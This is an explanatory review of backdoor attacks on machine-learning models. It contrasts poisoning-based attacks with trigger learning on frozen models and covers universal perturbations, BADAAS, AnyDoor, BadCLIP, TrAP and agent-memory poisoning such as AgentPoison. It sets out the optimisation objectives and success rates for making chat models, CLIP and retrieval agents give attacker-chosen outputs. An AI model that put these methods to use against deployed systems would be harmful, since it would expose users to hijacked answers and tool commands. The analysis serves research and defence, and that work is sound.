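# Backdoors with learned triggers: how they work on unseen queries and how they differ from attacks that train the model

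## What is a backdoor, and can one exist in an unmodified model?

A backdoor in a machine-learning system is a behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The system works normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner can test it at length and find nothing wrong. In two standard examples, a traffic-sign classifier reads a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign, and a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as an authorised user.

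In most backdoor attacks, known as model-training attacks, the attacker picks a trigger and teaches the model to respond to it, either by slipping doctored examples into the training data or by fine-tuning the finished model. In a smaller line of work, known as trigger learning, the attacker leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and uses optimisation to search for a trigger the model already responds to. Success depends on whether a trigger fitted to the inputs the attacker had also works on new images, new questions, and even classes of object that weren't used in the search.

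### One classifier, one trigger

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) used BadNets, the first backdoor attack on a deep network, against VGG-19, a widely used image classifier. Their images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel square on some of the training images, gave those images the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on all the training images. The trained network labelled 91.9% of ordinary test images correctly, but it gave the attacker's label to every test image from the other nine classes when the same square was stamped on it.

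The first figure is the clean accuracy and the second is the attack success rate, or ASR. Suppose a test set has 100 images, ten from each class, and the attacker wants the model to label every image with the trigger as "cat", the target class. If the model labels 92 of the images correctly without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 92%. To measure the ASR, the tester excludes the ten real cats, because the model should label them "cat" anyway, and adds the trigger to the other 90. If the model labels 81 of those "cat", the ASR is 90%. Including the real cats would give even a useless trigger an ASR of about 10%.

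Neither ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. A broken model that calls everything a cat has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 10%, so its owner would quickly notice. An ASR also applies only to one trigger in one position. When Li, Zhai and colleagues shifted their square trigger by two or three pixels at test time, the ASR dropped from 100% to below 50%.

### Systems that compare and retrieve

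Many of the newer attacks target systems that compare items with one another. These systems use an encoder, a network that turns a text or an image into a vector, called its embedding, so that similar items lie close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that a photograph and its caption have nearby embeddings. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a short caption for each candidate class, embeds the captions and the picture, and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's. Because the classes are just phrases, the user can swap in one that the attacker never considered.

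Retrieval-augmented generation applies the same kind of comparison to stored documents. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the retrieval step as

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

where $q$ is the user's query, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of documents $D_1,\dots,D_N$, $E$ is the encoder and $\sigma$ is a similarity score. The retriever is the component that does this and hands back the $k$ best matches. A language model then answers the query with those documents in view. Someone who can add words to the query can move $E(q)$, and someone who can add a document can put something at the place where $E(q)$ will land. Neither needs to touch a weight.

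### Two optimisation problems

A model with weights $w$ gives the output $f_w(x)$ on an input $x$. The trigger is $t$, the target class is $y^*$, and the loss $L$ is small when the output matches a given label. The input with the trigger in it is $x \oplus t$. For a patch on an image, $x \oplus t = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$, where, for each pixel, the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 (keep the original pixel) and 1 (replace it).

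A model-training attack with a fixed trigger solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_w(x\oplus t),y^*)\big] \qquad (t \text{ fixed})$$

and trigger learning solves

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_w(x\oplus t),y^*)\big] + \mu\,\rho(t) \qquad (w \text{ fixed}).$$

The first is the training objective of Li, Zhai and colleagues with its clean and poisoned parts written separately; $\lambda$ grows with the share of poisoned images. The second is a simplified version of the objective that *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used to look for triggers in ordinary models. The term $\rho(t)$ limits the size or visibility of the trigger. Without it, the search could return a trigger that covers the whole input with a picture of a cat, so Tao and colleagues used a penalty that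 rises steeply as the change nears a set bound.

The two terms in the model-training problem conflict because one set of weights must serve both ordinary and triggered inputs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) treats the problem as training a single model for two conflicting tasks. Learning a trigger for a frozen classifier avoids this conflict. The weights don't change, so the output on an unmarked input stays the same and clean accuracy cannot fall. However, the attacker has to use whatever pattern the search finds, while an attacker who trains the model can choose a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and train the model to respond to it.

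The search works much like training, except that it updates the trigger instead of the model's weights. The attacker puts the current trigger on a batch of inputs, runs the frozen model, measures how far the outputs are from the target class, and computes which small change to the trigger would reduce that distance. The attacker then makes the change, trims the trigger back to its permitted size, and repeats the process.

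The average over $x$ matters a good deal. With a single input in the average, the result is a classic adversarial example, a perturbation that fools the model on that one input and has to be computed afresh for the next. With many inputs the search must settle on one change that works tolerably on all of them. But the attacker only ever has a sample. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, a 2026 study of that title on networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions, sets the two quantities next to each other:

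$$F(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(Y,\delta)\big], \qquad \hat F_N(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(Y_i,\delta).$$

Here $g$ is the damage that a perturbation $\delta$ does to one received signal $Y$. The attacker can optimise $\hat F_N$, the average damage over the $N$ signals they have, and hopes that this also increases $F$, the average over all signals the system will receive. If the $N$ signals come from only a few classes, high average damage on them may be a poor predictor of the damage to other signals.

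*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two problems in a single objective over $t$ and $w$, with one term each for errors on clean inputs, failures on triggered inputs and the risk of detection. BadNets is the special case where the trigger is given in advance. Other attacks compute a good trigger first and then train the model on it, but Li, Jiang and colleagues warn that such triggers tend to overfit to one network. Holding $w$ fixed leaves only the trigger to learn, which their survey does not count as a backdoor attack.

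### Where the attacker's change can sit

A model-training attack changes the model's weights, usually through poisoned data. Li, Jiang and colleagues instead describe an attack on ResNet-18, another image classifier, that needed to flip 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored the weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid their attack in the code that computes the loss during training, and never saw the data or the finished model.

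An attacker can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add something to the system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, mention an attack that attaches a small extra network to an existing one, and place it outside the standard threat model because it alters the architecture. BadCLIP adds a prompt to CLIP, training it along with the trigger while CLIP's own weights stay frozen. In a retrieval system, the attacker adds a poisoned record to the knowledge base or to an agent's memory. AgentPoison pairs such records with a learned trigger in the query. Tran and colleagues class it as a "test-time" backdoor attack, separate from "training-time" attacks that alter the retriever or the language model.

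Last, the attacker may change only the input. AnyDoor, an attack on models that take both images and text as input, works this way. So does the clearest example from Tao and colleagues. They used an unmodified copy of VGG16, a network related to the one above, which had been trained on clean data and downloaded from a public library. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, that made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to one target class.

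### Universal perturbations

Input-only attacks of this kind had a name of their own before anyone called them backdoors. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the universal perturbation: one input change that alters a model's output on many different inputs. In the definition that *CaptionFool* (2026) restates, a perturbation $v$ is universal for a classifier $\hat k$ if

$$\hat k(x+v) \neq \hat k(x) \quad \text{for most } x \sim \mu,$$

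where $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images. Their algorithm built $v$ up by accumulation, adding the smallest pushes that would carry images out of the region where the classifier had them right. A small set of clean images was enough to make a perturbation that fooled the model on other images as well, as *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) notes. The perturbations also carried over to other network architectures, a property with the label "doubly universal".

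The idea spread quickly to other tasks. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its use in object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel of a picture), and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes its use in text classification and image retrieval. Most of this work uses gradients, and little of it uses evolutionary search, which needs only the model's outputs.

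Under the 2017 definition, a perturbation must be faint and only has to change the model's answer, with no target class. Adding a target class and allowing the perturbation to be visible gives the second of the two formulas above. The adversarial patch, also from 2017, already made both changes, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov single it out as the attack most similar to a pixel-pattern backdoor. Trigger learning for an image classifier is therefore mathematically the search for a targeted universal perturbation, and the disagreement is over whether to call the result a backdoor.

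### The dispute over the word

Many researchers use the word "backdoor" only when someone has tampered with the model. In a footnote, Li, Zhai and colleagues limit "backdoor attack" to methods that modify training samples. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) distinguishes a backdoor attacker, who can change the model's parameters, from an adversarial attacker, who cannot. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) still describes backdoors as typically resulting from data poisoning.

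The argument for this usage is mostly about what the attacker controls. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) concede that a universal patch looks like a "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of a clean model, but they note two differences. The attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, while a universal patch depends on the model. Backdoor triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. Goldblum and colleagues add that a planted trigger works on models of any architecture trained on the poisoned data, whereas perturbations that transfer across both inputs and models exist but are less effective.

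Li, Jiang and colleagues also distinguish the two by cause. They attribute adversarial weakness to differences between how models and people perceive things, whereas a backdoor exploits the model's capacity to learn an extra association that an attacker supplies. They also object that adversarial attackers must query the model many times for each perturbation and so often cannot act in real time. That objection holds for perturbations made for one input, but it has little force against a universal trigger, which requires one long search and can then be reused without another.

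Planted backdoors differ measurably from the triggers that can be found in clean models, though only in degree. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) computed universal perturbations for 240 models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and found that smaller perturbations were enough for the backdoored models. Training on a trigger seems to create a shortcut from every class to the target class, which the search for a perturbation then finds.

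Tao and colleagues make the fullest case for the wider usage, by analogy with software. A hole in a program is a vulnerability whether a saboteur put it there or a tired programmer did, and the person who exploits it need not care. Their definition has four conditions:

- the model is accurate on clean inputs;
- inputs with the trigger land in the target class;
- one and the same transformation does this for most inputs;
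- people still classify the altered input as they did before.

The conditions do not include how the weakness came about. The last condition allows visible changes, such as a sticker on a stop sign, because the sign is still a stop sign. On this point, Tao and colleagues also depart from the 2017 definition of universal perturbations, which they consider too narrow to cover patches, warped images or changes of photographic style.

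They then searched 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 such "natural" backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one sentiment classifier, adding a single everyday word caused 90% of positive film reviews to be labeled negative. To test whether their definition covered more than known attacks, they tried changes bounded in an image's frequency spectrum and got an average ASR of 89.40% across 20 models. These results weaken the claim that only planted triggers succeed often, but not the point about choice, since each trigger was whatever the search found.

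Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reverse the usual ranking and call earlier pixel-pattern backdoors "weaker versions" of universal perturbations, because the attacker has to change both the model and the input to get what an attacker using a universal perturbation gets by changing the input alone. In their view, a trained backdoor is worthwhile only where it does something a universal perturbation cannot. Their three examples are a one-pixel trigger on an ImageNet model; a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a certain name in a film review, so that nobody has to alter the input; and a switch to a different task, as when a model that counts faces starts to recognise individuals. Tao and colleagues point out that their patch on VGG16 was a fifth of the size of a planted patch from an earlier attack, but judging by the one-pixel example, planted triggers can be far smaller than that earlier patch.

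### BADAAS

A recent tool, BADAAS, does not fit either usage well. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes it as a backdoor attack that changes neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker can only send images to a deployed classifier and read its answers. The tool searches for a mask, a fixed pattern of local changes to brightness, colour or shape, that makes the classifier's ordinary answers correspond to the answers to a different question. It starts with 32 random masks, scores each by how well the classifier's answers on masked images separate the attacker's two groups, and breeds new masks from the better ones over hundreds of generations.

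The first victim model was a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy. The attacker used it to tell handwritten As from Bs, reading the output "4" as A and "8" as B. The best mask reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9645 on 2,000 letters kept out of the search. The second victim model was Falconsai's filter for unsafe images, which outputs "normal" or "nsfw". Three searches for a mask to make it distinguish black faces from white ones reached 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86. No single mask exceeded 0.66 for age or gender, where guessing gives 0.5. One search took about five hours and could need about 26 million queries.

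Cerreta and Costa explain the result as the activation of a bias already in the model. That may be right, especially for the face task, but they report accuracies only for masked images. The same classifier's score on unmasked faces would show how much the mask contributes to the 0.86 accuracy. The test images were new, but the search had used other images of the same classes, As and Bs, so the result doesn't show whether the method works on unseen classes.

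Cerreta and Costa call their attack, BADAAS, "inference-only" and "triggerless" because nobody installs anything. The first term is fair, but "triggerless" is odd, since every image goes through the same mask. BADAAS does lack a target class. The mask has to send As one way and Bs another, so accuracy on the second task replaces the usual attack success rate (ASR). The attacker supplies all the inputs and steals the use of the classifier, so no victim encounters a trigger unknowingly. The closest precedent is adversarial reprogramming, in which one perturbation makes an ImageNet classifier read handwritten digits. Cerreta and Costa distinguish their work by its black-box access and compact masks. Their claim to be first without access to data or parameters also depends on how "backdoor" is defined, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were already listing black-box universal perturbations in 2020.

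### The usage adopted here, and its edges

From here on, "backdoor" has the wide sense. A system has a backdoor if it works normally on inputs without the trigger and if one trigger, placed in many different inputs, causes a result that the attacker chose. The terms "model-training attack" and "trigger learning" indicate how the weakness arose. Using "backdoor" for both can make a 90% ASR on a frozen model seem comparable to a 90% ASR on a poisoned one, as if the two attackers had the same powers. A success rate should therefore be reported with what the attacker could read, change and send.

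In the opposite borderline case, the model has been tampered with but the input carries no trigger. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained models to give the target label whenever a chosen neuron dropped out, and left a 0.1% dropout rate running after deployment. The attacker sends the same ordinary image repeatedly until the neuron happens to drop out. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on about 46% of images within 500 queries and 92% within 2,500.

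| Case | What the attacker changes | Status in the wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Weights | Backdoor; model-training attack |
| Patch on an untouched VGG16 (Tao and colleagues) | Input only | Backdoor; trigger learning |
| Poisoned record that only triggered queries retrieve | Stored records and input | Backdoor; trigger learning if the attacker optimises the trigger |
| Poisoned record with no trigger | Stored records | Not a backdoor; nothing lies dormant |
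| Universal perturbation without a target | Input only | Not a backdoor; the attacker chooses no particular result |
| BADAAS | Input only | Borderline; one fixed mask but no target class |
| Dropout attack (Salem and colleagues) | Weights | Borderline; a dormant behaviour but no trigger in the input |

BadCLIP is hard to classify for a different reason. It counts as trigger learning by the definition above because CLIP's weights stay frozen, but the attacker also trains a prompt that the victim must then use. This lets the attacker shape both the trigger and the system's response to it, whereas the attacker who found the patch on VGG16 could shape only the trigger.

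## How is a trigger learned for a frozen vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes a picture and text together, so an attacker can prepare an attack in one and set it off or strengthen it through the other. Two designs published around 2024, AnyDoor and BadCLIP, do this. AnyDoor attacks chat models that answer questions about pictures, and changes only their inputs. BadCLIP attacks CLIP when it is used as a classifier, and adds a small trained network to the system.

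### AnyDoor

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by when they set up a harmful behaviour and when they activate it. An attack that trains the model sets up the behaviour during training and activates it much later with a trigger. An ordinary adversarial image does both at once, because the model misbehaves as soon as it processes the image. The paper's attack, AnyDoor, separates the two steps but carries out both after the model is in use. The attacker first adds the same perturbation to every image the model receives. The model then answers more or less normally until a question contains a trigger word, when it gives the answer the attacker chose.

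Lu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a robot that has a patterned sticker on its camera. Every picture the robot takes carries the pattern. Ordinary users get ordinary answers, but anyone who knows the trigger word can set off a harmful answer. In their experiments, they added the perturbation to image files rather than using a robot. They use the picture for setup because an attacker can alter thousands of pixels in far more ways than the few words of a question. They use text for activation because it is easier to say a word at the right moment than to get a camera to photograph a particular patch.

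Let $M(v,q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ about image $v$. The perturbation is $u$, the trigger word is $t$, and the attacker wants the answer $y^*$. Given $K$ sample pairs of images and questions, the attacker solves

$$\min_{u}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_1 L\big(M(v_k\oplus u,\;q_k\oplus t),\,y^*\big)+\lambda_2 L\big(M(v_k\oplus u,\;q_k),\,M(v_k,q_k)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards the harmful answer when the trigger word is present. The second keeps the answer to an untriggered question close to the one the model gives for the clean picture. The attacker can therefore use the model's own answers without knowing the correct ones, but needs the model's weights to compute gradients.

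AnyDoor can make ordinary answers worse even though the model is frozen, because it adds its perturbation $u$ to every picture, including those of innocent users. Ordinary and triggered inputs therefore place conflicting demands on the attack, as they do when an attacker trains the model, but here the attacker has to balance them by optimizing $u$ instead of the weights.

In exchange, the attacker can choose the trigger $t$ and the target output $y^*$ before the search begins, and the search learns only the perturbation $u$. If a defender discovers the trigger word and blocks it, the attacker can pick another, rerun the search and replace the perturbation without changing the model. Gao and colleagues had listed free choice of trigger as an advantage of planted backdoors over universal patches, and AnyDoor offers much of that advantage. This also makes AnyDoor a slightly unusual case of trigger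 learning, because the search produces the pattern that makes the model sensitive to the trigger, but the attacker picks the trigger itself.

### What AnyDoor achieved

Most of the tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Lu and colleagues ran each search for 500 steps, usually on 40 image-question pairs, and tested the result on 200 others. The perturbation was either noise over the whole picture, a patch in each corner, or a frame around the edge. The pairs came from VQAv2 (photographs with questions written by people), SVIT (photographs with questions written by GPT-4) and a set with pictures generated by DALL-E 3.

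The first number in each cell below is the ASR, here the percentage of triggered questions that the model answered with exactly the target sentence. The second is a BLEU score for untriggered questions, which measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of a reference answer. Identical wording scores 100.

| Perturbation (default size, 40 pairs) | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
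| Noise over the whole picture | 52.5 / 34.3 | 61.5 / 32.6 | 72.5 / 48.9 |
| Corner patches, 32 pixels wide | 3.0 / 60.1 | 65.0 / 33.7 | 85.0 / 50.7 |
| Frame, 6 pixels wide | 89.5 / 45.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 46.6 |

The frame was the most reliable trigger. On VQAv2, the corner patches had the highest BLEU score in the table but an attack success rate near zero, as expected of a perturbation that barely affects the model. Enlarging the patches to 48 pixels raised the attack success rate to 87.5% and lowered BLEU to 44.9.

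Lu and colleagues use BLEU to measure benign accuracy, but a score of 45 doesn't mean that 45% of answers are correct. An answer can change its wording and still be right, or keep most of its wording and get the key word wrong. It is therefore uncertain how much the perturbation worsens answers for ordinary users. Using 200 pairs in the search instead of 40 raised the frame's BLEU score on VQAv2 to 56.0 and its ASR to 96.5%, although the ASR on the DALL-E 3 pictures fell to 86.5%.

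The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ should let the attacker trade one goal for the other. Doubling $\lambda_1$ raised the ASR to 92.5% and lowered BLEU to 33.2, as expected. Doubling $\lambda_2$ lowered BLEU from 45.1 to 39.4, although it should have protected the ordinary answers and Lu and colleagues write that it did.

Most combinations of trigger and target answer work, though with a lower success rate on VQAv2. Over ten randomly matched pairs, the average ASR was 65.1% on VQAv2, 89.3% on SVIT and 90.6% on the DALL-E 3 set. The exception was a target written as a software command, the kind of output that would matter most if the model could operate tools. It succeeded 46.5% of the time on VQAv2 and never on the other two sets. Lu and colleagues attribute this to too short a search, which may be right, but they did not run a longer one.

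The trigger can also work without an exact match. A lower-case version of the capitalised trigger word still set off the attack in 59.5% of VQAv2 questions and 90.5% of SVIT questions. Lu and colleagues present this as flexibility, but it also makes accidental discovery more likely, because the model responds to inputs the attacker did not pick. When they let the trigger appear anywhere in the question, the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time on VQAv2, but ordinary answers got worse, with BLEU falling to 33.8 on VQAv2 and 7.8 on SVIT.

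Cropping and resizing the pictures changed the frame's attack success rate (ASR) by less than five percentage points. Random noise reduced it more, from 95.5% to 45.5% on the DALL-E 3 set. This matters for the sticker on the camera because a real lens adds blur and noise.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was just as vulnerable to the frame (89.5% on VQAv2) and somewhat less vulnerable to noise over the whole picture. Three other models from 2023 were also vulnerable to some degree. InstructBLIP was easier to attack than BLIP-2, and with MiniGPT-4 the difficulty was keeping answers unchanged when the trigger was absent. The researchers used a shorter target answer for InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, which tend to reply in a word or two. They do not report testing a perturbation learned on one model against another.

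### Later attacks on chat models

Some later attacks need no trigger word. *VisInject* (2026) builds on a method that averages the loss over many phrasings of the question, so that a single picture makes the model produce the target phrase however the user words the request. The method also sums the loss over several surrogate models, two to four in *VisInject*'s configurations. The attack has no dormant stage, so setup and activation again coincide, and everyone who asks about the picture gets the phrase. This image is "universal" only across questions, while AnyDoor's perturbation has to work across both questions and pictures.

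AnyDoor requires the victim model's weights, but this requirement looks less fundamental than it did in 2024. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) learns one perturbation that steers arbitrary pictures towards a chosen target on commercial models the attacker cannot inspect. On pictures not used to learn the perturbation, it raised the attack success rate over the strongest earlier universal method by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini-2.0. This attack, too, acts on every picture that carries the perturbation, without a second trigger in the text.

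Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reverse AnyDoor's arrangement in *Under the Skin*. They start with a model that already has a backdoor with a text trigger, and look for a change to the picture that activates it without the trigger appearing in the text. In these models, an image encoder and a connecting layer turn patches of the picture into vectors in the same space as word vectors, and the language model processes both together. The attacker can therefore look for a small change to the picture that makes part of its representation resemble the trigger word's.

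That search needs gradients only through the image encoder and the connecting layer. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, this cut the computation per step from about 233 trillion operations to 11 trillion. Wang and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 100 photographs each. The method found working triggers on five models, compared with three for direct optimisation through the whole model, though on two of the five it succeeded with only 4 of the 100 photographs. In this test it computed a separate change for each photograph, so it is more a low-compute way to make adversarial images for a compromised model than a way to learn one reusable trigger. The search itself changes no weights, but it relies on someone having changed them beforehand to create the backdoor.

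### BadCLIP

Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name in a CLIP caption, such as "a photo of a dog", with vectors learned from a few labelled images. This often raises accuracy and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. One such method, CoOp, learns a single set of vectors for all images. Its successor, CoCoOp, uses a small network to compute a new set for each image.

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, realised that a network of the second kind gives an attacker an opening. If the captions depend on the picture, then a mark on the picture can change the captions too. Their attacker is a company that offers prompt learning as a service. It knows CLIP's weights, which are public, and has 16 labelled images per class. (Another attack called BadCLIP, published at about the same time, poisons CLIP's training data and is a model-training attack.)

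Write $f$ for CLIP's image encoder, $g$ for its text encoder and $c_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th class name. The context generator $h_\theta$ is a network of two layers that reads the image features and outputs the vectors to place around the class name, four of them by default. The probability that image $x$ belongs to class $i$, out of $K$ classes, is

$$\tilde p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(h_\theta(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(h_\theta(x),c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

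where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant from CLIP's original training. In ordinary CLIP the term $h_\theta(x)$ would be a fixed phrase. Here $x$ appears on both sides of the comparison.

The trigger $\delta$ is a pattern of noise added to the whole image. BadCLIP trains it together with the generator's weights $\theta$, using one loss for triggered images and one for clean images:

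$$L_{\mathrm{tri}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log\tilde p(y^*\mid x+\delta)\big],\qquad L_{\mathrm{cle}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log\tilde p(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;L_{\mathrm{tri}}(\theta,\delta)+L_{\mathrm{cle}}(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The triggered loss is small when the system assigns marked images to the target class $y^*$, and the clean loss is small when it assigns unmarked images to their true class $y$. Under the bound, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 4, which is too small a change for a person to notice on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In their tests with other values, performance hardly changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.

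This optimisation problem combines the ones for model training and trigger learning. It minimises over both the trigger and some weights, but only the weights of the small added network.

### The two training stages

Both losses are differentiable, so the attacker could train $\theta$ and $\delta$ together from the start. Bai and colleagues found that this gave a worse solution, and suggest that the objective's two separate goals may be the cause. They therefore begin with a warm-up of three passes through the data, in which they leave the context generator at its random starting weights and update only $\delta$, using the triggered loss alone. This is meant to give the second stage a trigger that already has some effect. They then train $\delta$ and $\theta$ together for ten more passes on the sum of both losses.

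The warm-up had a modest benefit, mostly in clean accuracy. Combining results on seen and unseen classes over 11 datasets, it raised clean accuracy from 71.92% to 73.95%, and the attack success rate (ASR) only from 99.02% to 99.26%. On seen classes alone, the ASR was slightly higher without the warm-up.

Averaged over the 11 datasets, the finished system labelled 99.52% of triggered images from seen classes as the target. The ASR also stayed high on unseen classes and other datasets. Clean accuracy on seen classes was 79.55%, compared with 69.34% for CLIP with hand-written captions and 80.47% for CoCoOp without the attack. A customer who bought these prompts would gain about ten points of accuracy over plain CLIP and have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

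### Where the attack gets its strength

Normally the trigger reaches the image encoder directly and the text encoder through the context generator. Bai and colleagues tested these two routes separately by giving the image encoder and the context generator each a clean or a triggered image, in all four combinations. They then measured how close the resulting image features were to the caption features of the target class. Average similarity was highest when both components received the triggered image. The trigger moves the image features towards the target caption's features, and it also changes the caption's features to match the triggered image more closely.

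A two-dimensional map of the image features provides a second piece of evidence. Triggered pictures of different classes stayed apart in BadCLIP, whereas in backdoored models that handle images alone they tend to collapse into one cluster. If the image features still reflect the true class but the system answers with the target class, the captions must contribute much of the effect. Bai and colleagues call this indirect evidence, which seems fair, since such maps distort distances. The similarity analysis also measures only closeness to the target caption. A classifier picks the closest of all the captions, so a rise in similarity to one of them doesn't show how many pictures change label.

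### Is BadCLIP an attack on a frozen model?

BadCLIP falls between learning only a trigger and training the model, because the victim must use the context generator that the attacker trained. A user who downloads CLIP from OpenAI and writes their own captions is not running the system that Bai and colleagues attacked.

Bai and colleagues do not report, in the main experiments or the appendices, the ASR of a trigger $\delta$ learned against unmodified CLIP with hand-written captions, which would show how much the trigger achieves alone. Their closest test uses learned prompts that stay the same for every image, so the trigger can change only the image features. It reached an ASR of 95.31% on seen classes and 2.21% on unseen ones, but the attacker still trained the prompts along with the trigger. The warm-up stage also comes close, since it updates only $\delta$ for three passes, but they report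 no ASR for the trigger at the end of that stage.

Later work on universal perturbations partly fills the gap. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attack CLIP encoders as their developers released them. Their targeted objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),\,g(s))\big]$$

where $s$ is any text the attacker chooses. This is trigger learning in the strict sense: the caption stays where it is, and the perturbation has to bring every picture to it.

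Huang and colleagues' headline result, though, is for an untargeted version, which only pushes images away from their original embeddings. The perturbation destroyed an average of 75.6% of the original accuracy across eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders that weren't used in the search. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, would count as 75%. The bound on the noise was also three times BadCLIP's. The result shows that unmodified CLIP encoders have a serious universal weakness, but it can't replace the missing control.

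### Trained prompts in other systems

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) extends BadCLIP's approach to object detectors, mainly Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt. The attack, TrAP, keeps the detector's weights frozen and trains a small visible patch together with extra prompt vectors. Some of these vectors go into the text side, as in BadCLIP, and others go into each layer of the image encoder.

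Small patches are hard to learn because they provide a weak training signal, so TrAP, like BadCLIP, trains in stages. For the first ten passes, the patch is a fifth of the height and width of the object it covers, and for the last five it shrinks to a tenth. On a dataset of vehicles, this produced an ASR of 0.79, compared with 0.75 when the patch was small throughout.

As in BadCLIP, using prompts on both the text and image sides worked best, but here the image side contributed most of the effect. On the vehicle dataset, the ASR was 0.08 with text-side prompts only, adapted from BadCLIP's design, 0.64 with image-side prompts only, and 0.79 with both. This doesn't contradict the BadCLIP analysis, because the two triggers differ. One is a patch on an object and the other is noise over the whole picture. The results do suggest that the importance of the text side depends on the system.

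The detector experiments also show that a high attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading. In one variant, the trigger should make objects of a chosen class disappear, and the text-only version had a perfect ASR of 1.00 on the vehicle dataset. Yet the detector's average precision for that class, which measures how well it finds and ranks the objects, was 78.57 both with and without the patch. Raj and Arora explain that a model can get such a score by suppressing the class in every picture, triggered or not. They count a disappearance attack as successful only if average precision is good on clean pictures and falls by at least half on triggered ones.

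TrAP depends heavily on the victim using the attacker's prompts unchanged. Adding an article before the target's name in the text prompt cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.79 to 0.04. The researchers suspect that training overfitted to the one wording and expect that more varied wordings would help, but they did not test this.

Many chat models join a public image or audio encoder to a public language model through a small connector. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker leaves the encoder and language model frozen and trains only the connector, on public data with a small poisoned set mixed in. As with BadCLIP, checking the weights of the large pre-trained models would show no changes, because the backdoor is in the small part that the attacker supplied.

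## How is a trigger learned for a retrieval system or agent memory?

In a retrieval system, as in BadCLIP, the attacker can change both of the things being compared, here the query and a stored record. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an optimisation problem. The attack plants a few records in the memory of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. It then learns a trigger of two to six tokens (words or pieces of words) that should make any query containing it retrieve those records.

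Without a trigger, a planted record mainly affects queries close to its topic. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested false memories planted in AI assistants. In the tests on how assistants respond to users, the attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time on queries close to the planted goal, and at most 1% of the time on queries far from it. A retriever is supposed to return relevant records, so a record about holidays has little effect on a question about tax. A trigger has to make the retriever return the planted record even when it is irrelevant to the query.

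### Records, queries and access

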